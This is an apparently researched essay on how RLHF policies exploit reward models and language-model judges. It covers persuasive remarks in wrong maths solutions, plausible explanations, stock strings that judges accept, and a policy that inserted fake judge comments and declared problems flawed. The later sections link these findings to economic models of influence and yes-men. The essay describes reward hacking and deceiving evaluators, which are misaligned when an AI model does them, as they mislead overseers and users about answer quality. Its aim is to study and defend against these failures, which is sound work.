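Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested whether raising a learned score persuades real people, using a reward model to choose chatbots' replies in political conversations. They trained the reward model on people's conversations with GPT-4o but used it with other chatbots in later studies, so its predictions had to carry over both to a different chatbot's writing and to later conversations with people.

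In the second study, they assigned two versions of Llama 3.1 to four conditions: no extra training for persuasion, selection of replies by the reward model, imitation of about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, or both. The effects on persuasion and accuracy were:

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
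| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |

Imitation gave the chatbots persuasive examples but no score to maximize, and it hardly changed how persuasive they were.

Selection added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the added claims would account for only about a third of a point. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the reward model also responded to something other than the number of claims.

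The average gain was small for models that companies had already trained extensively, but the results differed between studies. Selecting from 12 replies had no effect in the second study (−0.08 points), while selecting from 20 raised persuasion by 0.80 points in the third, which used a partly different set of models. The researchers also gave chatbots or the reward model information about each participant. None of these methods added more than one point, so most of the persuasive effect came from arguments that worked on many people.

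Choosing among 12 or 20 replies is mild optimization, so the experiment measures only how a moderate exploit transfers. A policy trained against the same score for thousands of steps might become far more persuasive, or it might find replies that the reward model rates as persuasive but human raters do not.

### When an exploit carries over to people

The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues derived can also show when an exploit will transfer, with rater error as the property of interest. Under weak optimization,

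change in average rater error ≈ Cov(rater error, training reward) / β

If the answers that people overrate also tend to have high training rewards, optimization produces more answers that people overrate. If overrating and reward are unrelated, the reward can rise without the answers becoming more misleading. A developer could estimate the covariance between overrating and reward before training by asking both ordinary annotators and experts to rate a sample of the starting policy's answers.

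An estimate from ordinary answers becomes less useful as optimization grows stronger. In the earlier example with four answers, the starting policy might give the plain correct answer 60% of the time, the confident wrong answer and the padded answer 20% each, and the gibberish once in a million. Average rater error would then start at 0.2 points. In the optimal policy, it would rise to 2.2 points at strength 1, then fall to 1.7 at strength 3 and almost to zero at strength 5, where 99% of the answers would be gibberish that no person would accept. The policy misleads people most at a moderate strength, before it mainly exploits model error. Actual training may never reach the gibberish, so the policy may keep misleading people.

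For a bias to transfer, many raters must also share it. A reward model mostly treats one annotator's slip, or a mistake caused by a passing state such as fatigue, as noise. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the answer annotators had rejected in 26% of pairs. A separate language model often disagreed with the annotators on these pairs too, so many were probably ambiguous or mislabelled. But rewriting answers in a more positive tone made mismatches with the annotators' choices more common, which suggests that model error also contributed.

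Some of a reward model's biases come from its pretrained language model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that learned from identical comparisons but kept different values because they started from different language models. There is no particular reason to expect a policy that exploits such a difference to persuade people. The same problem arises when developers use a language model to simulate a person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), simulated people scored 64 for how closely their belief changes matched those of real people, compared with 80 for a human reference. A chatbot that learned to persuade simulated people might be much less persuasive to real ones.

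A reward model can match people's average preference and still disagree with them about particular answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time, yet disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of the pairs. Two evaluators choosing at random would disagree on about 50%. Optimizing against such a model might make answers more sycophantic without producing the kind of sycophancy that people like. When the researchers trained the models to penalize sycophancy, disagreement with people rose to 44.4%, although the answers they then preferred may have been better.

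Finally, the policy's users must resemble the people whose ratings trained its reward model. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could teach a policy to endorse mistaken moral claims, and users who resemble those voters would probably approve. But Community Alignment's annotators would, on average, slightly prefer an answer that challenged the claim.

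## Language-model judges that respond to argument

A language-model judge usually has fixed weights, so a policy can search for its errors just as it can with a frozen reward model. But the judge also responds to the reasons in an answer, so a good or bad argument can change its verdict. Some of this responsiveness is desirable, since a judge that ignored a valid proof would be useless. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ideal in which models that decide legal questions are open to the parties' arguments but not unduly swayed by an advocate's skill.

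### Persuasive remarks in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant remarks could raise the grade of a wrong mathematics solution. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes in calculation, logic or notation. People checked that each solution could be followed. Fourteen language models then graded the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added remark.

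There were seven kinds of remark. Some claimed that the judge had approved similar work before (consistency), that the solver's effort deserved a fair return (reciprocity), or that a logical model would naturally agree (identity). Others cited an expert or a majority, flattered the judge, or asked for pity. The table covers four judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5) on all six benchmarks. The averages include cases where the remark lowered the grade.

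| Appeal | Cases with a higher grade | Average change, four judges | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | 23 of 24 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | 20 of 24 | +1.8% | about 0 |
| Authority | 18 of 24 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | 16 of 24 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | 11 of 24 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | 7 of 24 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

These effects are small. A 3% rise on a grade of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point, and the largest single rise among these judges was 8%. The judges' initial leniency was a bigger problem. Without an added remark, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions average grades of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the benchmark. Partial credit may explain some of that, but a policy could still get most of the available reward from this judge by submitting wrong solutions with no persuasive remarks.

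The judges did not share all human weaknesses either. Claims of majority support lowered GPT-4o's grades on every benchmark. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found that such claims also lowered grades from Llama 3.1 8B, which graded answers from 1 to 10. A note that most reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered its grade by about half a point, while a note that most had found it unhelpful lowered it by 1.6 points. Appeals to pity also worked poorly in Hwang and colleagues' test, and *Judge AI* (2026) reports that sympathy for a party influenced human judges but not language models deciding legal cases.

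In other respects the remarks worked much as arguments do. When Hwang and colleagues asked a judge to reason step by step, the bias tended to grow, because the persuasive language appeared in the judge's own justification. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not those to identity or reciprocity. Combining two appeals had a larger effect than using one. Consistency and identity together raised one judge's grades by 6% to 11%.

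Comparing two solutions side by side did not remove the bias. An appeal to consistency raised a solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%, but its rival's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Most of the gain came from comparisons that would otherwise have been ties.

### Ordinary explanations

A policy may not need persuasive remarks. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied 14 judges that read both images and text. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. Each question had one proposed answer, and 96 of these answers were wrong. The judge saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but no reference answer. The proposed answer came alone, with a plain justification, with the step-by-step reasoning that had produced it, or with an argument using one of 41 persuasion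 techniques.

| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when given a plain justification and 12.5 points less often when given deliberate persuasion. Across the 41 techniques, ratings of how rhetorical the arguments were did not correlate with how far they misled the judges.

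The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. Let W be the share of wrong answers it rejects, C the share of correct answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

ability to discriminate: d′ = z(W) − z(C)

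threshold for acceptance: c = ½(z(W) + z(C))

A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. For the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. The judge-by-judge analysis gives nearly the same result. Explanations made the judges more lenient without making them clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which offset most of the extra mistakes. A developer who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss the change. A policy trained against such a judge would gain from adding a plausible explanation to any answer, right or wrong.

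The content of the explanation mattered. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when the explanation was generic text that gave it no specific support, and much more likely when the explanation came from another question. This resembles persuasion, and people in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* likewise accepted more AI answers when they saw reasoning.

Two judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with a plain justification. The rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of images. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for one judge but lowered it by one point for another,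 so a developer would have to test it on the judge in question.

### Strings with no content

Some judge failures involve no argument. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge marked this as correct, even though it had been given the reference answer.

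They then gave various judges ten such strings, some of them only punctuation or a blank space, as answers to questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time on average, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which had judged the failed run, accepted 66.8%. On ordinary answers, its verdicts agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so its performance there did not reveal the weakness, as was also the case with the reward models that preferred gibberish.

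Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges combined good judgement with fairly few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges accepted more of the strings, so larger judges were not reliably safer. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the largest model's false acceptances on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves the problem itself and then confuses its own solution with the one it should be grading. But on general reasoning questions, removing the question only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

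Training on counterexamples worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added the results to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time, although none had appeared in its training data. It still agreed with people on ordinary answers.

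An empty answer would not persuade a person, so a judge's acceptance of it is almost entirely model error and should be classed with adversarial examples. A plausible explanation is closer to persuasion because it supports a specific claim, loses its effect when attached to the wrong question, and can also sway people. Hwang and colleagues' remarks fall between the two because they are meaningful sentences that a person might find flattering or reassuring, but they contain no mathematical reason to raise the grade.

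A policy can also learn to write text that looks like an argument but works mainly on models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that policies trained against judges that reason before grading learned to give false justifications for not doing a task and to praise their own answers. These answers also scored well with stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. A person who asked for an essay would probably not accept an excuse for not writing it, so an exploit that transfers between judges may not transfer to people.

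### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems whose answers they could check. The policy that solved the problems was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. It graded each solution eight times without seeing the reference answer, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure the results.

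The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and declare problems flawed, all of which might also influence a hurried person. It also inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. A human grader would probably not mistake such a comment for their own opinion, so a single training run produced both exploits that might work on people and one that probably would not.

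Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was the same model with a different prompt. It read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r, and both roles improved through training. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap:

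(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability may be worth more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

However, the critic was optimized against the same judge and also learned to exploit its weaknesses. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which risked leaving too little room to explain subtle mistakes. Even then, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions late in training, although it was prompted to.

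When the judge was weaker and could not reason before answering, the critic often invented quotations or errors. Letting the policy reply to the critic kept this judge more reliable and raised its accuracy almost to that of the standard judge with a critic. The replies helped even though they were full of capital letters and accusations rather than careful argument.

A critic that can identify the correct verdict may still struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with correct labels, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. Another critic, trained to persuade the frozen judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. These results come from mathematics, where a critic can often point to a definite error. The judge may have much less to check when the argument is about a contested value judgement.

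### Persuasion or a pattern in human text

In human writing, praise and expert approval often come before a favourable verdict, so a model trained to predict such text might raise a grade after a compliment simply because it has learned that pattern. This alone would not distinguish it from a person, whose deference to experts may also be a learned habit. A more useful distinction is whether the remark changes the judge's assessment of whether the solution is correct, or only the grade. In the first case the judge has been persuaded in a meaningful sense, and in the second it is reproducing a pattern.

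Asking a judge for its reasons does not reliably reveal what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels stating an answer's source or date changed judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. Researchers have therefore looked at judges' internal activations.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 50 judges on a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations, matched them 84.6% of the time. Length could explain much of the probe's accuracy, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. A judge can thus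 contain information about which answer is better and still give the wrong verdict, though the probe's success does not prove that the judge uses that information.

Experiments that alter the activations provide stronger evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined three models that answered factual questions correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer. The user's opinion entered the computation several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and then biased the retrieval. Disabling a small set of components that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy in one model and left its factual accuracy largely intact, so the model had apparently kept the knowledge it needed. Different components were responsible when the user only asked whether the model was sure, so models probably yield to pressure through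 more than one mechanism.

These models answered questions rather than graded solutions, and none of the experiments tested flattery of a judge. A direct test would add a compliment to some wrong solutions and a neutral remark of the same length to others. Researchers would then record the grade, a probe's estimate of whether the solution is correct, and the judge's own answer to the problem with the remark still in context. If only the grade rose, the judge would be following a verbal pattern. If the probe's estimate and the judge's own answer also moved towards the mistake, the compliment would have changed the judge's assessment of the solution. The probe's estimate and the judge's own answer are both needed because *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) shows that persuasion can change a model's stated beliefs without a matching change in its behaviour.

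Cai and colleagues' results come closest to such a test. On a set of easy questions, their judges answered 93.2% correctly, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. This suggests some judges accepted claims they could have refuted. But the judges answered the questions without seeing the explanations, and reading them may have changed their assessment.

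## Which economic models fit which evaluator

Economic models of pay and promotion describe workers who gain from a favorable evaluation. In some models the evaluator is a formula, such as a sales commission, that pays the same for a given result however the worker achieved it. In others the evaluator is a person who may suspect the worker of trying to shape their opinion. These two kinds of evaluator resemble a frozen reward model and a human rater, respectively, but only if certain assumptions hold about what the evaluator knows and how it reacts.

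### Fixed scoring rules

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers would respond strongly to a bonus. Most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for the part the employer measures can draw effort away from the rest.

*Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) gives the example of a salesman in an electronics shop who can put effort into selling or into service. Suppose the company values both equally, but its performance measure gives selling a weight of 0.8 and service 0.2. If effort e on either task costs the salesman e²/2, a bonus of b per point leads him to put 0.8b into selling and 0.2b into service. A larger bonus increases both but leaves the ratio at four to one.

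A measure can also be right on average and still misdirect effort. George Baker showed this in a 1992 model, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) restate in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. A worker chooses an effort a, which is also the probability that the work turns out to be valuable. The probability of earning the bonus is μa, where μ varies from day to day and averages 1. The worker knows each day's μ before choosing, but the employer does not. If effort costs ca² and the bonus is b, then

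worker's effort = μb / (2c)

best bonus = 1 / (1 + Var(μ))

Suppose μ is 0.2 on half of all days and 1.8 on the others, so its variance is 0.64. With a bonus of 1, the worker puts in 0.2 times the ideal effort on half the days and 1.8 times the ideal on the others. After compensating the worker for that effort, the employer keeps 36% of what it would have kept with an undistorted measure. Cutting the bonus to 0.61 raises this to 61%. A developer with a distorted reward model can similarly weaken the incentive by strengthening the KL penalty or stopping training earlier.

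Baker's model explains why a score rises faster than quality. In the example, the average score rises by 1.64 points for each point of quality. But quality never falls, however large the bonus, because more effort always produces more valuable work. The model therefore accounts for wasted effort but not for overoptimization, in which quality declines. A model of overoptimization needs an action that raises the score but lowers quality.

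Baker and colleagues describe several such actions. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings had grown since the previous year, so they manipulated the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Mechanics at Sears earned commission on the repairs customers authorized, and they misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. The commission was a fixed formula, but the mechanics exploited it by persuading people. If a reward model has learned its raters' mistakes, a policy can likewise exploit it with answers that would mislead those raters.

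### Evaluators who form opinions

Paul Milgrom developed the theory of influence activities in 1988, both alone and with John Roberts. The two summarized it in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, eds., 1990). Employees spend time trying to sway managers, for example by polishing their credentials instead of doing their current work. The organization loses that time, may make worse decisions, and is hampered by any rules it adopts to limit the lobbying.

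Managers cannot simply promise to ignore such efforts. A manager might want to motivate staff by promising to promote the most productive worker, but when the time comes, the manager will prefer whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Employees foresee this and work on looking qualified. Milgrom and Roberts note that a manager can sometimes undo the distortion by allowing for each employee's motives, but this fails when the motives are unclear or the information is too complex. For instance, the US Congress relies on the military for information about military spending and cannot separate real security needs from career ambitions and rivalry between the services.

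Freezing a reward model lets its developer commit to a scoring rule that a manager would abandon. If the developer successfully trains the model to ignore compliments, later compliments won't raise its scores. But because the model is frozen, it also can't adapt to a trick the developer did not foresee.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows why workers might conform to a supervisor's opinion even if the supervisor does not enjoy agreement. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the reasoning. A supervisor has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine, and asks a worker to investigate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the supervisor can judge the worker's effort only by how close their two estimates are. This rewards careful investigation, which tends to bring the worker's estimate closer to the truth and so to the supervisor's,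 but it also rewards finding out what the supervisor thinks. A worker who measures 10 and hears that the supervisor expects 6 does better to report something nearer 6. Prendergast finds that firms may therefore do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest.

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a listener who reasons perfectly. The persuader commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal in each situation, and the listener knows the rule. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and a rater approves any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct. If all answers look alike, the rater approves none. Now suppose the policy writes a convincing argument for every correct answer and for three-sevenths of the wrong ones. Half of the convincing answers are then correct, so the rater approves them all, which is 60% of the total. The rater makes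 no more mistakes this way than by rejecting everything.

A trained policy resembles a rule fixed in advance, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer, but raters rarely know the rule. Raters who knew it would do at least as well on average as if they ignored the answers. When the task is to judge whether an answer is right, a rater who ignores it and always gives the more likely verdict is wrong at most 50% of the time. In one of Wen and colleagues' settings, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. Counting "not sure" as a rejection may explain some of the excess over 50%, but the result does not suggest that the raters understood the policy well.

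### An evaluator who expects influence

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models a manager's output as the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the output and base the next wage on the ability they infer from it. The manager can appear more able by working harder, but employers anticipate this and subtract the effort they expect, so their estimates of ability are right on average. The manager still has to make the effort, because employers would underestimate the ability of a manager who worked less than they expected. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors, but the results remain qualitatively the same.

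Economists call this signal jamming. In Holmstrom's model the effort is useful, since it adds to output. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, applies the idea to effort whose only purpose is to change someone's mind. Adapted to a rater, the signal is what an answer looks like:

signal = true quality + influence + noise

If quality averages zero, an evaluator who gives the signal a weight w estimates

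estimated quality = w × (signal − expected influence)

so that, on average,

overrating = w × (actual influence − expected influence)

The weight depends on how reliable the signal is. If true quality and noise vary equally, w is 0.5.

Suppose the influencer gains one point for each point on the evaluator's estimate and loses i²/2 points by exerting influence of size i. Another unit of influence always raises the estimate by 0.5, whatever the evaluator expects, so the influencer increases i until the loss from another unit, which is i, reaches 0.5. An evaluator who expects this subtracts 0.5 from the signal and is right on average, so the influencer loses 0.125 points and gains nothing. An evaluator who expects no influence overrates the answer by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. If the influencer exerts no influence while the evaluator still expects 0.5, the evaluator underrates the answer by 0.25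 points, which is why the influencer keeps exerting influence.

Powell finds that influence increases with the weight on the signal, how much the influencer cares about the decision, and how far the two sides disagree. An evaluator who relies heavily on how an answer reads therefore invites more influence than one who can check it independently.

### The same calculation for a frozen reward model

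A reward model has no expectations, but its training data affect its scores in a similar way. If the answers in those data contained little influence, the reward model treats a persuasive tone as evidence of quality and continues to do so as the policy uses it more. With a weight of 0.5 and no subtraction for expected influence, influence of 0.5 adds 0.25 points to the score, influence of 2 adds one point, and influence of 10 adds five, so the bias grows until something stops the policy from changing.

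For a worker, what stops it is the cost of effort. A policy does not get tired, and writing a flattering sentence costs it no more than writing a plain one. The closest equivalent is the KL penalty. Suppose the amount of influence in the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution with variance v. Moving its average up by i, with the same spread, uses i²/(2v) nats of KL divergence. With a penalty of strength β, the policy then maximizes

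w·i − β·i² / (2v)

which has the same form as the influencer's problem. The best amount of influence is wv/β. With w = 0.5 and both v and β equal to 1, it is 0.5, exactly as for the influencer above. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02 it is 25, and the reward model would overrate the average answer by 12.5 points. Real training would stop long before that, and the reward model's response would probably not remain linear so far outside its training data. But the calculation shows that a weak KL penalty makes influence very cheap.

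Whether the multitasking model applies also depends on how training limits KL divergence. Suppose accuracy and persuasiveness vary independently in the starting policy's answers, and training has a fixed KL budget of 2 nats. If the reward model scores only accuracy, average accuracy can rise by two standard deviations. If it gives persuasiveness equal weight, each rises by only 1.4. With a fixed KL penalty instead of a fixed budget, accuracy rises as much as it would have without the reward for persuasiveness, unless more persuasive answers tend to be less accurate. A length limit can create such a conflict, because reassurance then takes up space that evidence could have filled.

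### Whether the evaluator adjusts

A human evaluator will not necessarily correct for influence. Delfgaauw and Souverijn prove that a supervisor who prefers certain tasks distorts a worker's effort in the same way as a badly designed performance measure. If the manager of the electronics shop cares mostly about service, the salesman will neglect selling. In both cases, the employer's best response is to tie less of the worker's pay to the evaluation. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, reach a similar conclusion about supervisors who favour particular employees, and add that firms will often adopt bureaucratic rules for rewards even though they know the rules are inefficient.

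Annotators who get no feedback have little chance to learn how much influence to expect, so they probably behave more like a fixed formula than like Holmstrom's employers. Regular chatbot users have a better chance to learn this.

The rise in approval that Wen and colleagues measured does not show whether their evaluators adjusted for persuasiveness. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, so even a perfectly rational evaluator would have marked both down by the same amount, and the trained policy's answers would still have looked better. A more direct test would be to tell some raters that training had made the answers more persuasive. If those raters approved fewer answers than the others, they would be adjusting.

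Even a rater who adjusts in this way may not improve training. Subtracting the same amount from every answer leaves their order unchanged, so the same answer wins each comparison and the reward model learns the same preferences. Similarly, the employers' subtraction in Holmstrom's model corrects their estimate but doesn't weaken the manager's incentive to work. To weaken the incentive, a rater has to recognize influence in the particular answer and give it less credit, which lowers w. General suspicion protects a person deciding how far to trust a chatbot, or a developer deciding whether to release one, but it does little to change what the policy learns.

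The distinction also applies to language-model judges. Telling a judge to be conservative may just raise its threshold for accepting any answer, as general suspicion does. Cai and colleagues' measure, d′, would show whether the judge had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons is another form of adjustment, but it lowers the weight only on tricks that raters see through.

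### Whose opinion the policy can see

A yes-man needs to know what the supervisor thinks. A policy in training receives the prompt, which may contain the user's opinion, but it isn't given the opinions of the annotator who will compare the answers. The yes-men model therefore fits better when the user and the annotator are the same person.

Suppose raters prefer answers that match their own views, and the public is evenly split on some question. If the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, agreeing with the opinion in the prompt always matches the rater's view. If an independent annotator rates them, agreeing matches the rater's view only half the time, and so does disagreeing. If 70% of independent annotators hold one view, a policy does best by expressing that view whatever the user says. Independent annotators would therefore teach a policy to repeat popular opinions, while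 people who rate answers to their own prompts would teach it to agree with whoever is asking.

Some annotation falls between these cases. InstructGPT's annotators compared answers to prompts that mostly came from other people, but OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather receive themselves, so they may have rewarded agreement with opinions they did not hold. The Chatbot Arena users in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison rated answers to their own prompts and strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the yes-men model, but it would also fit a simple liking for agreement, which the model does not require. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also chose between answers to their own requests but favoured such agreement much less, so the evidence is mixed.

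The two explanations lead to different predictions about questions whose answers people can check. Prendergast's supervisor rewards conformity only because he has no better measure of the work, so conformity should disappear once the true value is known in time to base the worker's reward on it. A rater who likes agreement for its own sake might still reward it. Developers could test this by comparing how much raters favour agreement on similarly worded questions with and without an answer key.

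Supervisors can address this problem by withholding their opinions until the worker has reported. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses often do the opposite, and suggests that their own superiors judge these bosses by whether their subordinates agree with them. Users also reveal their opinions, usually while explaining what they want. They can get a more independent answer by asking the question before giving their view. Developers can test for the problem by adding opposite opinions to otherwise identical prompts and checking whether the policy's verdict changes.

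### Planning and selection

The KL calculation produced the same amount of influence as the economic model without assuming any planning. Economic models usually assume that people choose actions by considering their consequences, and the term "influence activity" seems to require a purpose, since it means effort made to improve an evaluator's opinion. In the KL calculation, the policy only has to produce answers that vary in how persuasive they are, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more common.

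Selection depends on variation in how persuasive the policy's answers are. If they are all equally persuasive, v is zero in the formula wv/β, and training cannot increase the policy's use of influence. A worker could think of a trick that nobody had tried, but training can only reinforce tricks that the policy has already produced. The policy's answers change during training, though, so tricks that were absent at the start can appear later.

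Selection also differs from planning in how it treats the future. In Holmstrom's model, a manager works hard early in their career, when employers know little about their ability and each result changes employers' opinion. If ability and luck are equally uncertain at first, the latest result has a weight of 1/2 in employers' estimate of ability in the first period, 1/3 in the second and 1/10 in the ninth. The reward for effort therefore shrinks as employers learn the manager's ability. If ability keeps changing, employers never become certain of it, and the manager still has a reason to work hard.

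Standard RLHF gives the policy no comparable incentive to build a reputation, because training scores each answer separately. An honest answer gets no credit for the trust it would earn from a user next month. The developer does have a reputation to maintain, and each new version of its chatbot renews users' uncertainty about quality. Concern for reputation might therefore lead the developer to make the chatbot more accurate. Training on long-term outcomes, such as whether users return, would bring the policy closer to the manager's situation, but it could reward exploiting trust as well as earning it.

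Selection alone is enough to explain ordinary sycophancy and overconfidence. But a policy that can reason about its evaluator could do things that selection alone doesn't explain, such as working out what a new kind of rater would like or behaving differently when it expects someone to check its answer.

### Hiding the evaluator from employees

Economists had little rigorous evidence about influence at work until de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) reported a field experiment in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. They worked with two Chinese provincial governments that employed 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships. Most of the graduates wanted a permanent post and needed a good evaluation to get one. Each had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader.

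The researchers randomly chose one supervisor for each employee as the evaluator. They told two-thirds of the employees who their evaluator was at the start of the evaluation period, and the rest only at the end. They did not tell the supervisors in either group.

VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022) reports that when employees knew which supervisor was their evaluator, that supervisor rated them 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did. When employees did not know, the gap was 0.02 points. The evaluator was chosen at random, so evaluators had no other reason to be more favourable on average. Some supervisors found out about their role, but de Janvry and colleagues found almost the same gap among those who had not.

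Hiding the evaluator's identity also improved the employees' work:

| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the supervisor who was not the evaluator (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluator (1–7) | +0.05, not significant |
| Monthly pay, including bonuses | +2.3% |

Colleagues had no say in promotions, so employees had little reason to try to win their favor. The extra pay came from bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. Among nurses, who earned bonuses for night shifts, pay rose by about 6%, although that estimate comes from only 193 people and is imprecise. About a quarter of the original employees left the study before the final survey, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but the rates were similar in both groups.

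Much of the influence consisted of real work. Employees who knew their evaluator said a larger share of their tasks came from that supervisor, and they improved more in the areas the supervisor considered important. The evidence of flattery and personal favours is indirect. Employees who did not know their evaluator were three percentage points less likely to call relations with supervisors the hardest part of the job, compared with an overall rate of 15%.

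Evaluators from an employee's home county gave ratings 0.19 points higher, but only when the employee knew who the evaluator was. This suggests that the favouritism arose because employees found it easier to influence someone from home, rather than because evaluators spontaneously preferred employees from their own county.

### What the experiment suggests for raters

De Janvry and colleagues explain their results with a model in which employees divide their time between work that both supervisors value and efforts to please only one of them. If either supervisor could be the evaluator, the expected return on pleasing one of them falls by half, while the return on work that both value stays the same. With n equally likely raters, the return on catering to one rater's tastes would fall to 1/n of its value with a single known rater. Drawing raters at random from a varied group should therefore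 discourage a policy from learning any individual's preferences.

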